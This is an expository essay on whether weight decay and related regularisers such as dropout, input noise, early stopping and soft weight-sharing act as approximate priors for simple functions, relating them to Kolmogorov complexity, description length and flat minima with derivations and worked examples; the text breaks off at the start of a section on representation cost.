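# Weight Decay and Other Regularisers as Approximations to a Preference for Simple Functions

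## The claim and the ideas it uses

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, by a small fraction at every training step. It is standard for image classifiers and large language models and usually improves their performance, but researchers disagree about why. One explanation rests on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest account that fits the facts. On this view, small weights correspond to simple functions, so weight decay uses little computation to approximate an ideal learner, which would find the shortest computer program that fits the data. No algorithm can carry out that ideal search, so such an approximation would be valuable.

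Weight decay is one of many regularisers, which are changes to training meant to improve a model's performance on new data, even if it then fits the training data less well. Others include stopping training early and adding noise to the inputs. Several other regularisers also tend to keep weights small, so the same explanation might cover them.

### Networks, training and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero. It repeats this through several layers to produce its output. The values of the weights, written together as $\theta$, determine which function the network computes.

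Training starts from random weights and a set of examples, each an input with its correct answer, or label. The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but uses only a small random batch of examples at each step.

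The goal, though, is for the network to do well on inputs it wasn't trained on. A network that only stored its training examples would have a training loss of zero but no basis for handling a new input. This kind of failure, where a network does well on the training examples but badly on new data, is called overfitting. Underfitting is doing badly on the training examples themselves. Classical statistics guarded against overfitting by limiting how many different functions a model could represent. Musat (2026) points out in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that this doesn't explain why modern networks generalise well, since they have enough capacity to memorise large amounts of random noise. Something other than limited capacity must lead them to functions that generalise.

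Weight decay is one candidate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write its original form as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on the current batch, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of each weight that disappears. Under plain SGD the same steps result from leaving the update rule alone and adding a penalty to the loss:

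$$L_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda' = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

where $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The check takes one line. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda'\theta$, a step multiplies it by $\alpha$, and $\alpha\lambda'\theta = \lambda\theta$, exactly the amount that weight decay removes.

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence already fails for SGD with momentum, which steps along an average of recent gradients. It fails more seriously for Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights that have had large gradients hardly shrink. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimisers of this kind no penalty strength reproduces true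 weight decay. Their fix, AdamW, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. In their image-classification experiments, its test error was 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with the penalty.

If Adam's scaling factors stayed fixed, AdamW would still be minimising a penalty, a sum of squares in which weights with historically large gradients count for more. The factors actually change at every step, so this is an intuition about single steps and not a description of a whole training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay setting for language models. AdamW as usually written multiplies this setting by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.0003, each step would remove 0.003% of a weight. Ten thousand steps with no opposing gradient would remove about a quarter of it.

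A weight norm measures the total size of a network's weights. The two common ones are the sum of squares (L2, which weight decay shrinks under plain SGD) and the sum of absolute values (L1). Suppose a network needs two weights that add up to 4. The sum of absolute values is 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, but the sum of squares is 16 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so an L2 penalty favours the even split. The pull of an L2 penalty also weakens as a weight approaches zero, whereas the pull of an L1 penalty stays constant and can bring small weights all the way to zero.

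Both norms depend on the weights, so networks that compute the same function can have different norms. In a ReLU network, where the only non-linearity replaces negative values with zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the norm but not the function. Any link between norms and simplicity therefore has to depend on the function's representation cost, which is the smallest norm with which a given architecture can compute that function.

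### Why the data cannot choose

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of why a learner needs to prefer some functions over others. An unknown function $f$ maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19 (after 18 comes 0 again). The learner is told that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$.

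Nearly everyone would guess 0, from $f_1(x)=x$. But the cubic

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x \pmod{19}$$

passes through the same three points, because the added product vanishes at each of them, and it predicts $f_2(0)=9$. Nor is this a freak case. Altogether $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and they divide exactly evenly among the 19 possible answers at 0. Restricting the search to polynomials of degree three or less doesn't help. Multiply the added product by any constant from 0 to 18 and the result still fits, and each constant gives a different value at 0, so every answer has exactly one such polynomial behind it.

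The textbook remedy for overfitting is to search a smaller class of functions. There are only $19^2=361$ straight lines $a_1x+a_0$, against 130,321 polynomials of degree up to three, so a line that happens to fit three points is much less likely to be a coincidence. However, the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ also has 361 members, including $f_2$, which multiplies out to $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$. This class looks contrived, but the counting argument applies equally to both. A small class protects against overfitting, but the three points can't show which small class contains the truth. The no-free-lunch theorems make this point in general. A fixed rule such as "prefer low degree" doesn't solve the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that it is disastrous for $10\lfloor x/10 \rfloor$, the function that rounds down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

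### Ways to measure simplicity

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity. For a function $f$, $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$ on a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. The program for $f_1$ is little more than "return x". A function on the same 19 numbers with no pattern needs a table of its values, which takes about 81 bits at 4.25 bits per entry. Most functions are patternless because there are few short programs. Programs of 70 bits or fewer can compute fewer than one in 800 of the possible tables.

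No program can compute $K$. Trying programs from the shortest upwards and stopping at the first with the right output fails because some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them beforehand. No other method works either. Suppose a program could compute $K$, and pick a number $N$ far larger than that program's length. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds $N$. That string would have a description much shorter than $N$ bits, which contradicts its complexity being greater than $N$. We can still find upper bounds, since any program that prints a string shows that the string's $K$ is at most the program's length.

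$K$ also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Given an interpreter for language B written in language A, any B program can be run in A by adding the interpreter to it, so $K_A(f) \le K_B(f) + c$ with the same $c$ for every $f$. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, reports that many people date the field's beginning to this result, the invariance theorem. The constant is small relative to the complexity of very complex functions, but it can be much larger than the complexity of simple ones. An interpreter may be thousands of bits long, while the modulo-19 functions need at most about 81 bits plus some overhead. In a language with $f_2$ built in as a basic command, the cubic is the simple function. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior distribution amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language.

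A prior is the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing data. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how well the hypothesis predicted the data, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a function $f$ gets roughly $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If one function needs 20 bits and another needs 30, the first starts out 1,024 times as probable, and that ratio doesn't change if both fit the data perfectly.

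Description length expresses the same trade-off in bits and has the advantage that one can use it with any code, computable ones included. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the two-part version: choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data with its help. In the modulo-19 example, suppose the receiver already knows the three inputs and wants the outputs. Sending these as they are costs 12.7 bits. Sending the two coefficients of a straight line costs 8.5 bits and leaves nothing to correct, a saving. Sending the four coefficients of the cubic costs 17 bits, more than the raw data, so the cubic has explained nothing. This verdict depends on the code too: if sender and receiver had agreed beforehand on the rigged class, the cubic would also cost 8.5 bits.

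Priors and codes are interchangeable, because an ideal code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for something of probability $p$. If $K(f)$ is the length of the hypothesis, the function with the shortest two-part description is the one with the highest posterior probability under the prior $2^{-K(f)}$. Statisticians call this function the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. Applying this to a network requires choosing a code for its weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that one must round the weights to some precision, and that the precision affects the trade-off between the two parts of the description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the prior over weights determines which functions count as simple under the description length.

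Circuit size instead measures how much computing a function requires. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) counts the AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the function to a given accuracy. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" can be written as ($a$ OR $b$) AND NOT ($a$ AND $b$), which takes four gates.

A small circuit always has a fairly short description. By Jacot's count there are at most $(3T^2)^T$ circuits with $T$ gates, so about 21,500 bits are enough to specify any circuit of 1,000 gates. But a short program may need a large circuit, because the program can loop for a very long time, while a circuit cannot loop and needs separate gates for every pass. Preferring small circuits is therefore a poor substitute for preferring short programs on tasks where the running time greatly exceeds the length of the program. One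 advantage of preferring small circuits is that the search for the smallest one that fits some data is finite, although nobody knows a method much better than brute force.

### The argument in four premises

With these notions in hand, the explanation of weight decay comes apart into four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. A penalty on the weights acts as a prior over functions or as a code length.
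2. Small weights mean a simple function, in the sense of a short program or a small circuit.
3. Training finds the fit that the penalty prefers.
4. Simple fits predict new data well.

Musat makes the strongest version of the claim. He proves that for one type of network, which applies the same layer repeatedly and stores its weights at fixed precision, the smallest possible weight norm matches $K(f)$ up to a logarithmic factor. He concludes that, with the right penalty strength, the best solution of the weight-decay objective compresses the data about as well as the MAP estimate under the universal prior. Jacot makes a similar argument about circuit size. He relates it to a norm on the weights of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, and argues that deep networks thereby implement a "computational Occam's razor".

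Musat and Jacot mostly prove results about the second premise, and they are fairly open about what their proofs don't cover. Musat says that his main results apply only to global optima and don't address how training reaches them. He also says that AdamW-style decay breaks the classical interpretation of the penalty as a prior. Jacot's theorem uses a weighted L1 norm, in which weights that affect the output more count for more, whereas weight decay shrinks a different norm. Even perfectly minimising the weighted L1 norm would guarantee only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size, so a task solvable with 1,000 gates might get a circuit with a million.

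Ebtekar and colleagues are sympathetic to the fourth premise, provided that "simple" means short given everything the learner already has access to. They are more cautious about the third, writing that it is not yet clear whether practical optimisers minimise Jacot's norm. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) raise a more radical doubt. They argue that weight decay "is never useful as an explicit regularizer" in modern networks and instead helps by changing the course of training. If they are right, then even if small weights mean simple functions and simple functions predict well, neither fact explains why weight decay works.

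## Weight penalties and other regularisers as priors and codes

Explaining weight decay as a preference for simple functions requires the penalty on the weights to act as a prior over functions or as a code length. The penalty is exactly equivalent to a prior over the weights or a code length for them, and the derivation takes a few lines. But the code is incomplete, and the result for weights does not automatically extend to functions.

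### From a prior to a penalty

Suppose that before seeing any data the learner expects each weight to come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $t$, independently of the others:

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{t\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{w^2}{2t^2}\right)$$

The MAP estimate, here the setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, maximises this prior density times the probability that the network assigns to the labels. Equivalently, it minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which is

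$$-\log p(D\mid\theta)+\frac{1}{2t^2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

plus terms that don't depend on the weights. The left-hand term is an ordinary training loss. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, go through the standard cases: it is the cross-entropy loss when the network outputs class probabilities, and squared error when the labels are numbers with Gaussian noise. The right-hand term is the L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ with

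$$\lambda'=\frac{1}{t^2}$$

A narrow prior therefore means a strong penalty. A width of $t=0.1$ gives $\lambda'=100$ for a loss summed over all the examples. Training code normally averages the loss over the $N$ examples instead, so the penalty coefficient must also be divided by $N$, which gives $1/(Nt^2)$. With 50,000 examples that is 0.002, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the penalty shrinks every weight by 0.02% in each step of plain gradient descent.

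The L1 penalty comes from a different prior, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails:

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|w|}{b}\right)$$

For a Laplace prior with scale $b$, the same steps give a penalty of $|w|/b$ per weight. The variance of this prior is $2b^2$, so a standard deviation of $t$ gives a penalty strength of $\sqrt{2}/t$, or about 14 when $t=0.1$.

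None of this is a reason to expect Gaussian weights. In *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, Nowlan and Hinton admit that this prior is hard to justify theoretically for networks with several layers, and they defend it on the grounds that it works. They also report that David MacKay got better generalisation by giving each layer its own penalty strength, and so its own prior width. (They state the variance as $1/\lambda$ for a penalty of $\lambda\sum w^2$. It should be $1/(2\lambda)$, but the error matters only when deriving the prior from the penalty.) In practice, people choose the strength by trying several values on held-out data, so the "prior" comes partly from the data.

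### From a prior to a code

The same prior also gives a code, at the ideal price of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The sender first has to round each weight, because a Gaussian gives any exact real number probability zero. If the grid of allowed values has spacing $\epsilon$, much smaller than $t$, then the probability of a grid value is close to $\epsilon\,p(w)$ and its code length is

$$\log_2\frac{t\sqrt{2\pi}}{\epsilon}+\frac{w^2}{2t^2}\log_2 e$$

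where $e\approx 2.718$ is Euler's number. Take $t=0.1$ and $\epsilon=2^{-10}$, about a thousandth. A weight of zero costs 8.0 bits and a weight of 0.1 costs 8.7 bits. The squared-weight penalty sees only the last 0.7.

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp derived weight decay in this way in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. The receiver already knows the inputs, and the sender transmits a trained network's weights, followed by the corrections to its outputs. If both parts use Gaussian codes with widths fixed beforehand, the total description length is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared weights, plus a constant. Hinton and van Camp conclude that the success of weight decay vindicates "this crude MDL approach", where MDL stands for minimum description length.

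As long as the architecture and precision are fixed, the constant is the same for every setting of the weights, so dropping it does no harm. But the penalty then measures only a small part of the description. For weights drawn from the prior, that part averages 0.72 bits out of 8.73, or about 8%.

Weight decay leaves out the fixed eight bits per weight, so it doesn't account for the number of weights or their precision. A million zero weights take eight million bits in this code but add nothing to the weight-decay penalty. Moving from a grid spacing of $2^{-10}$ to one of $2^{-30}$ adds 20 bits to every weight without changing the penalty. Hinton and van Camp call the neglect of precision a terrible waste of bits, since a network takes far fewer bits to describe if some of its weights can be sent very roughly. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach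 to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a tiny weight can hold a lot of information in its later digits. In their example, 0.02234 (1117/50,000) is more complex than 0.1 (1/10) in a code for fractions, yet the L2 penalty on 0.1 is about twenty times as large.

The Gaussian code also doesn't capture patterns across weights, because it encodes each weight separately. If a thousand weights all equal 0.3, it still uses 14.5 bits for each one. A layer that copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs has 100 weights equal to one along the diagonal and 9,900 zeros. "Copy the input" describes this layer completely, but the Gaussian code uses about 87,000 bits. If the 100 ones move to random positions, describing those positions takes about 800 bits in any code, yet the Gaussian code length and the L1 and L2 norms stay the same. This code alone therefore can't explain any link between small norms and short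 programs.

### An argument from entropy

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, give a bolder derivation, in which weight decay approximately minimises Kolmogorov complexity itself. They start from a theorem about strings whose characters are independent draws from one distribution. As such a string gets longer, its expected Kolmogorov complexity per character approaches the entropy of the distribution, which is the average number of bits per character under an ideal code. They then treat a network's $n$ weights as draws from a Gaussian, compute the entropy as $\frac12\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ plus a constant, and conclude that

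$$K(f)\approx\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[W^2]+\text{constant}$$

so that minimising the complexity amounts to weight decay.

However, the Gaussian in their calculation has a standard deviation of exactly 1. The average of $W^2$ under that distribution is 1 for every network, so the entropy is a constant and there is nothing to minimise. The squared weights come back only if one averages over the network's actual weights instead. The result is then a cross-entropy, the length of the actual weights in a code designed for a standard Gaussian. This is Hinton and van Camp's code length with $t=1$. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller and colleagues state this version correctly, with the condition that the widths are fixed in advance.

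One could instead let the width of the Gaussian follow the weights. The entropy is then $\log_2(s\sqrt{2\pi e}/\epsilon)$ bits per weight, where $s$ is the root mean square of the weights, and it behaves quite differently from weight decay. With a grid of $2^{-10}$, the average cost per weight is:

| Root mean square of the weights | Code of fixed width 0.1 | Code refitted to the weights |
|---|---|---|
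| 0.1 | 8.73 bits | 8.73 bits |
| 0.05 | 8.18 bits | 7.73 bits |
| 0.025 | 8.05 bits | 6.73 bits |

Shrinking the weights soon stops saving bits under the fixed code, but under the refitted code each halving of the weights saves another bit per weight, until they are hardly larger than the grid spacing. This happens because the grid spacing stays fixed as the weights shrink, so the receiver gets each weight to fewer significant digits. Minimising entropy therefore pushes the weights towards lower relative precision. Its gradient with respect to a weight $w$ is $w/s^2$, which is weight decay that gets stronger as the weights shrink.

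The theorem doesn't fit trained networks well either. It concerns the average over random strings, and the weights of the copying layer are anything but independent draws. There is also a difference between the complexity of the weights and that of the function. A program can read in the weights and run the network, so

$$K(f)\le K(\theta)+c\le\sum_i \text{bits}(w_i)+c'$$

where the constants cover the program that runs the network and the details of the architecture and the code. These inequalities go one way only. A network with a short code computes a simple function, but a simple function may sit in a network with a very long code. And since each weight costs at least eight bits in the fixed code of the example, the bound for a network with a million weights never drops below eight million bits, however hard weight decay pulls. What survives of the entropy argument is that weight decay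 reduces one part of an upper bound on $K(f)$, and usually a loose one.

### The most probable weights depend on how one writes them

A prior over weights determines a prior over functions, in which each function gets the total probability of all the weights that compute it. Training with weight decay searches for the single point of highest density instead of adding up these probabilities, and that point depends on how the weights are parameterised.

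Suppose a network multiplies its output by a positive scale factor $s$, and stores it as $u=\ln s$. The learner's prior for $u$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the most probable value is $u=0$, which means $s=1$. Now write the same beliefs as a density over $s$. The density is

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln s)^2}{2}\right)$$

and its peak is at $s=1/e\approx0.37$. The beliefs haven't changed: the chance that $s$ lies between one half and two is 51% either way. But a density is probability per unit of length, and equal lengths of $u$ aren't equal lengths of $s$. The factor $1/s$ corrects for the stretching. Mathematicians call this factor, in any number of dimensions, a Jacobian determinant. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) uses the same distribution to explain the effect, and points out that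 it disappears when the transformation is linear or the determinant is the same everywhere. Measuring all weights in different units is harmless, then, and taking logarithms isn't.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that one can rewrite any model so that any chosen setting of the parameters maximises the posterior. The full posterior doesn't have this problem. The ratio of posterior to prior density at a point doesn't change either, because the same factor divides both. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) uses this fact in a proof. But approximating the posterior can bring the problem back. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, show that current approximations for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, assign different densities to different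 parametrisations of the same function.

In practice the change usually goes further, because people apply the same weight decay to whatever parameters the code stores. Decay on $s$ pulls the scale factor towards 0, while decay on $u=\ln s$ pulls it towards 1. These are different priors over functions, and the choice between them is a programming decision made for reasons other than simplicity.

In terms of codes, the dependence on coordinates comes from leaving out the precision. A grid of spacing $\epsilon$ for $u$ corresponds to a grid for $s$ with spacing of about $\epsilon s$, which is finer for small values and coarser for large ones. If the sender changes the grid along with the coordinates, the factor $s$ in the spacing cancels the factor $1/s$ in the density, and every value keeps its code length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, write down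 a two-part code that includes the precisions and note that ignoring them gives the MAP estimate. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the peak of a density does not move if one measures the density against a notion of volume that transforms with the coordinates, which is the geometric counterpart of changing the grid.

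Could a learner look for the most probable function directly? Qiu and colleagues tried this. Their objective adds a correction to the usual log-posterior:

$$\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\tfrac12\log\det \mathcal{J}(\theta)$$

The matrix $\mathcal{J}$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in each weight, averaged over inputs. The correction favours settings of the weights where such changes hardly alter the function. On a test problem with curves built from sine and cosine waves, where the prior was correct by construction, this method found more probable functions than ordinary MAP estimation did, with lower test error.

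For neural networks, this score is infinite whenever some change in the weights leaves the function unchanged, because the determinant is then zero. Rescaling the weights around a unit in a ReLU network is such a change. The user also has to choose which inputs to average over, and that choice affects which function counts as most probable. Qiu and colleagues built an approximation that avoids the infinities and scales to large networks. They found that ordinary MAP estimation often matched its accuracy, although the approximation tended to give better-calibrated probabilities. So the arbitrariness of the coordinates may not reduce accuracy much in practice, but it does undermine the claim that weight decay finds the function that the prior favours most.

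### Charging for precision, repetition and zeros

L2 regularisation penalises only the size of each weight, which raises the question of whether other regularisers penalise the rest of the description.

Hinton and van Camp's own proposal charges for precision. Instead of a single value, each weight gets a Gaussian distribution $Q$ with its own mean and spread, and training adjusts both. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value from $Q$, and sends it at the full price under the agreed prior $P$, with a very fine grid. This sounds expensive, but the receiver gets a refund. Once the receiver has the weights and the corrections, and therefore the correct outputs, they can run the same learning algorithm, recover $Q$, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they don't count towards the cost. The price is $\log(1/\epsilon P(w))$,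 the refund is $\log(1/\epsilon Q(w))$, and in the difference the precision $\epsilon$ cancels. On average each weight costs

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2-\sigma_P^2+(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}$$

in natural units, of which one is worth 1.44 bits. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two Gaussians. With a prior of mean 0 and width 0.1, a weight of 0.1 with a spread of 0.01 costs 3.3 bits. If the network can tolerate a spread of 0.05, the cost falls to 1.2 bits. A weight whose distribution is the same as the prior costs nothing at all, because it carries no information. The counterweight is that noise in the weights makes the outputs worse, so the corrections get longer.

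Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting how effective peptide molecules are, with 128 inputs per molecule, 105 training cases and a network of 521 weights. Errors are relative to always guessing the average, which scores 1. The network scored 0.967 without a penalty and 0.317 with ordinary weight decay at a carefully tuned strength. With noisy weights, it scored 0.286 in the run with the lowest training objective out of five. That is a small improvement on one dataset, and they call the results preliminary. Weight decay reached 0.291 when they raised its strength gradually and chose the final value on the test data, which they acknowledge is cheating.

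They also report a failure. When they counted the full description length of the weights in the objective from the start, training quickly produced a network with all its weights equal and its output fixed at the average, which is useless for prediction. They avoided this by starting with a twentieth of that term and raising it in stages. Yet the useless network had the lowest total description length of all the solutions they found. They call this a serious embarrassment, either for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing the weights. The problem seems more likely to be their way of describing the weights, since their code still can't express most kinds of structure, and a better code might have given the useful network the shorter description. But the result shows that optimising a code length more faithfully doesn't automatically give better predictions.

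Their exact calculation works only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later replaced it with random sampling, which works for most networks, and added a simple rule for deleting weights.

Favouring repeated weight values requires a different prior. In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, Nowlan and Hinton (1992) call a set of weights simple if it has high probability under a mixture of several Gaussians, whose centres, widths and mixing proportions adapt during training. Suppose one Gaussian is centred at 0.3 with a width of 0.005 and accounts for half the weights. A weight of 0.3 then takes one bit to name the Gaussian and 3.7 bits to give the value, compared with 14.5 bits in the earlier code. This prior pulls weights towards the nearest centre instead of towards zero, and the pull is stronger for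 narrower clusters.

In an experiment from the conference version, a network received a random pattern of ten bits and a copy shifted by one place, and had to classify the shift as left or right. A good solution repeats the same weights at every position. With 100 training cases, an unregularised network got 67.3% of the test cases right. Stopping early got 83.5%, and weight elimination, a penalty that pushes small weights to zero but leaves large ones mostly alone, got 89.8%. The mixture with ten Gaussians got 97.1%. The final weights had no noticeable cluster at zero, so a prior centred on zero was wrong for this task. On a second task, predicting sunspot numbers, the mixture learned something close to one narrow and one broad Gaussian, both centred on zero, and its lead over weight elimination was smaller. Neither comparison included plain weight decay, but the contrast between the tasks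 suggests that a weight penalty works better when its code suits the solution.

Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, used the method to reduce the file size of neural networks. They fixed one Gaussian at zero with a share of 0.999. Naming that Gaussian takes 0.0014 bits, and naming any other takes about ten bits or more, so the code strongly favours zeros. After retraining, they rounded each weight to the centre of its cluster. A small network for recognising handwritten digits shrank by a factor of 64, while its accuracy went from 98.11% to 98.06%. Most of the information in the original weights had no bearing on the function, and an L2 penalty doesn't penalise this excess. Their training objective multiplied the code length of the weights by 0.005, so the result doesn't minimise the total description length.

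An L1 penalty also produces zeros, but under a Laplace prior of width 0.1 each zero still takes 7.2 bits on the same grid. To shorten the message, the sender has to switch to a code that lists the positions of the non-zero weights, as one does after pruning (deleting unimportant weights). If 50,000 out of a million weights are left, their positions take about 290,000 bits and their values perhaps 440,000 more, for a total of less than a tenth of the eight million bits needed to send every weight separately. Musat uses a sparse code of this kind to connect the weight norm with program length.

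### Noise, dropout and early stopping

Several other common regularisers don't look like codes for weights at all, but turn into L2 penalties when the model is linear.

For input noise, take a model that predicts $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and add independent noise with variance $s^2$ to every input during training. The noise is as often positive as negative, so the cross terms average out and the expected squared error is

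$$\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i-y\Big)^2+s^2\sum_i w_i^2$$

This is exactly an L2 penalty. In a non-linear network that already fits the data well, small input noise instead adds a penalty of about $s^2\sum_i(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, the squared steepness of the function. This penalty has an advantage over weight decay because steepness depends only on the function, not on how its weights are written. But it measures smoothness rather than description length. For example, a function that rounds down to a multiple of ten takes a very short program, but its jumps are infinitely steep.

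Dropout randomly switches off inputs or hidden units during training and scales up the rest to compensate. If a linear model keeps each input with probability $q$, the expected squared error gains the term

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

Summed over the training set, this is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each weight, proportional to the sum of the squared values of its input. The penalty per squared weight is a hundred times as large for an input that is on in all of 1,000 examples as for one that is on in ten. Equivalently, the prior on the rare input's weight is ten times as wide. This prior gives a legitimate code even though it depends on the data, because it depends only on the inputs, which the receiver already has in Hinton and van Camp's set-up. The code is arguably more sensible than one that uses a single width for all weights. The exact formula does not hold for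 dropout on the hidden units of a deep network.

Early stopping limits how far the weights can travel. For linear regression with gradient descent from zero, one can follow each direction in weight space separately. If $h$ is the curvature of the loss in some direction, $w^*$ the value that fits the training data best, and $\alpha$ the learning rate, then after $k$ steps the weight has reached

$$\big(1-(1-\alpha h)^k\big)\,w^*$$

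whereas training to the end with an L2 penalty gives $\frac{h}{h+\lambda'}w^*$. Both leave directions of high curvature almost alone and hold back directions of low curvature, about which the data say little. The two roughly agree if $\lambda'=1/(\alpha k)$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, that means $\lambda'=0.1$. For curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, early stopping then reaches 100%, 63% and 9.5% of the best-fitting value, and the penalty 91%, 50% and 9.1%. So early stopping behaves like a prior whose variance, $\alpha k$, grows with training time.

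Real networks start from random weights rather than zero, so stopping early keeps them close to those random weights. Early stopping can still be read as a code. Hinton and van Camp remark that random initial weights can be sent with no net increase in message length, so it is reasonable to count only the bits needed to describe how far the weights have moved. But this code differs from that of weight decay, and the same function may have a short description in one and a long description in the other.

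### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

A minimum of the loss is flat if the weights can change a lot before the loss rises, and sharp if small changes raise it substantially. At a flat minimum the sender can round the weights coarsely, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. A preference for flat minima therefore penalises precision in the weights, which weight decay does not do. People usually measure sharpness by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

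Kristiadi and colleagues recount an objection by Dinh and colleagues that measures of sharpness change when one re-expresses the network, even though the function is the same. For example, let $f(x)=v\max(0,ux)$, with a single training example $x=1$, $y=1$ and the loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $uv=1$ computes the same function. The sum of the second derivatives at such a point is $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 for $u=v=1$ and 100.01 for $u=10$, $v=0.1$. The second setting is about fifty times as sharp by this measure, so sharpness can't by itself explain how the function does on new data.

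Kristiadi and colleagues reply that the problem comes from leaving the units of length in weight space implicit. Second derivatives depend on these units, which change with the coordinates. If one writes the units explicitly as a matrix $G$, called a metric, and measures sharpness by $G^{-1}H$ instead of the Hessian $H$, then the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ stay the same under any change of coordinates. But this holds for every metric, so it doesn't identify which metric goes with good generalisation, and they say that finding better measures of generalisation isn't their aim. They also leave aside symmetries, where two different points in the same coordinates compute the same function. The two-weight example is a symmetry, so their method doesn't resolve it.

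Description length gives a more direct answer for this example. When $u$ grows tenfold and $v$ shrinks tenfold, $u$ can be stored with ten times as much error and $v$ with only a tenth as much. The bits saved on $u$ equal the bits added for $v$, so the total number of bits for precision stays the same. The number of bits for size changes, because a prior of fixed width gives $u=10$ a long code. Hinton and van Camp's formula includes both, so different settings for the same function still have different code lengths, but it makes sense to describe a function by the setting with the shortest code. In this small network that setting is the balanced pair $u=v=1$, which also has the smallest $u^2+v^2$, here both the sharpness and the weight norm. Taking the minimum over all settings removes the arbitrary scale, and for a weight norm that minimum is the representation cost.

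## Which functions can be computed with small weights

The second premise of the argument links small weights to simple functions. For networks with real-valued weights, exact results show that small weights can compute functions that bend little when there is one hidden layer, and functions that pass their input through few dimensions when there are a great many layers. Neither property is the same as having a short program, and the same function can need large weights at one depth and only small weights at another.

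### From weights to functions

For a network with $L$ layers of weights and the sum of squares as the norm, the representation cost of a function $f$ is

$$R_L(f)=\min_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}\|\theta\|_2^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the weights $\theta$ compute. This turns a penalty on weights into a penalty on functions:

$$\min_\theta\big[\text{loss}(f_\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2\big]=\min_f\big[\text{loss}(f)+\lambda R_L(f)\big]$$

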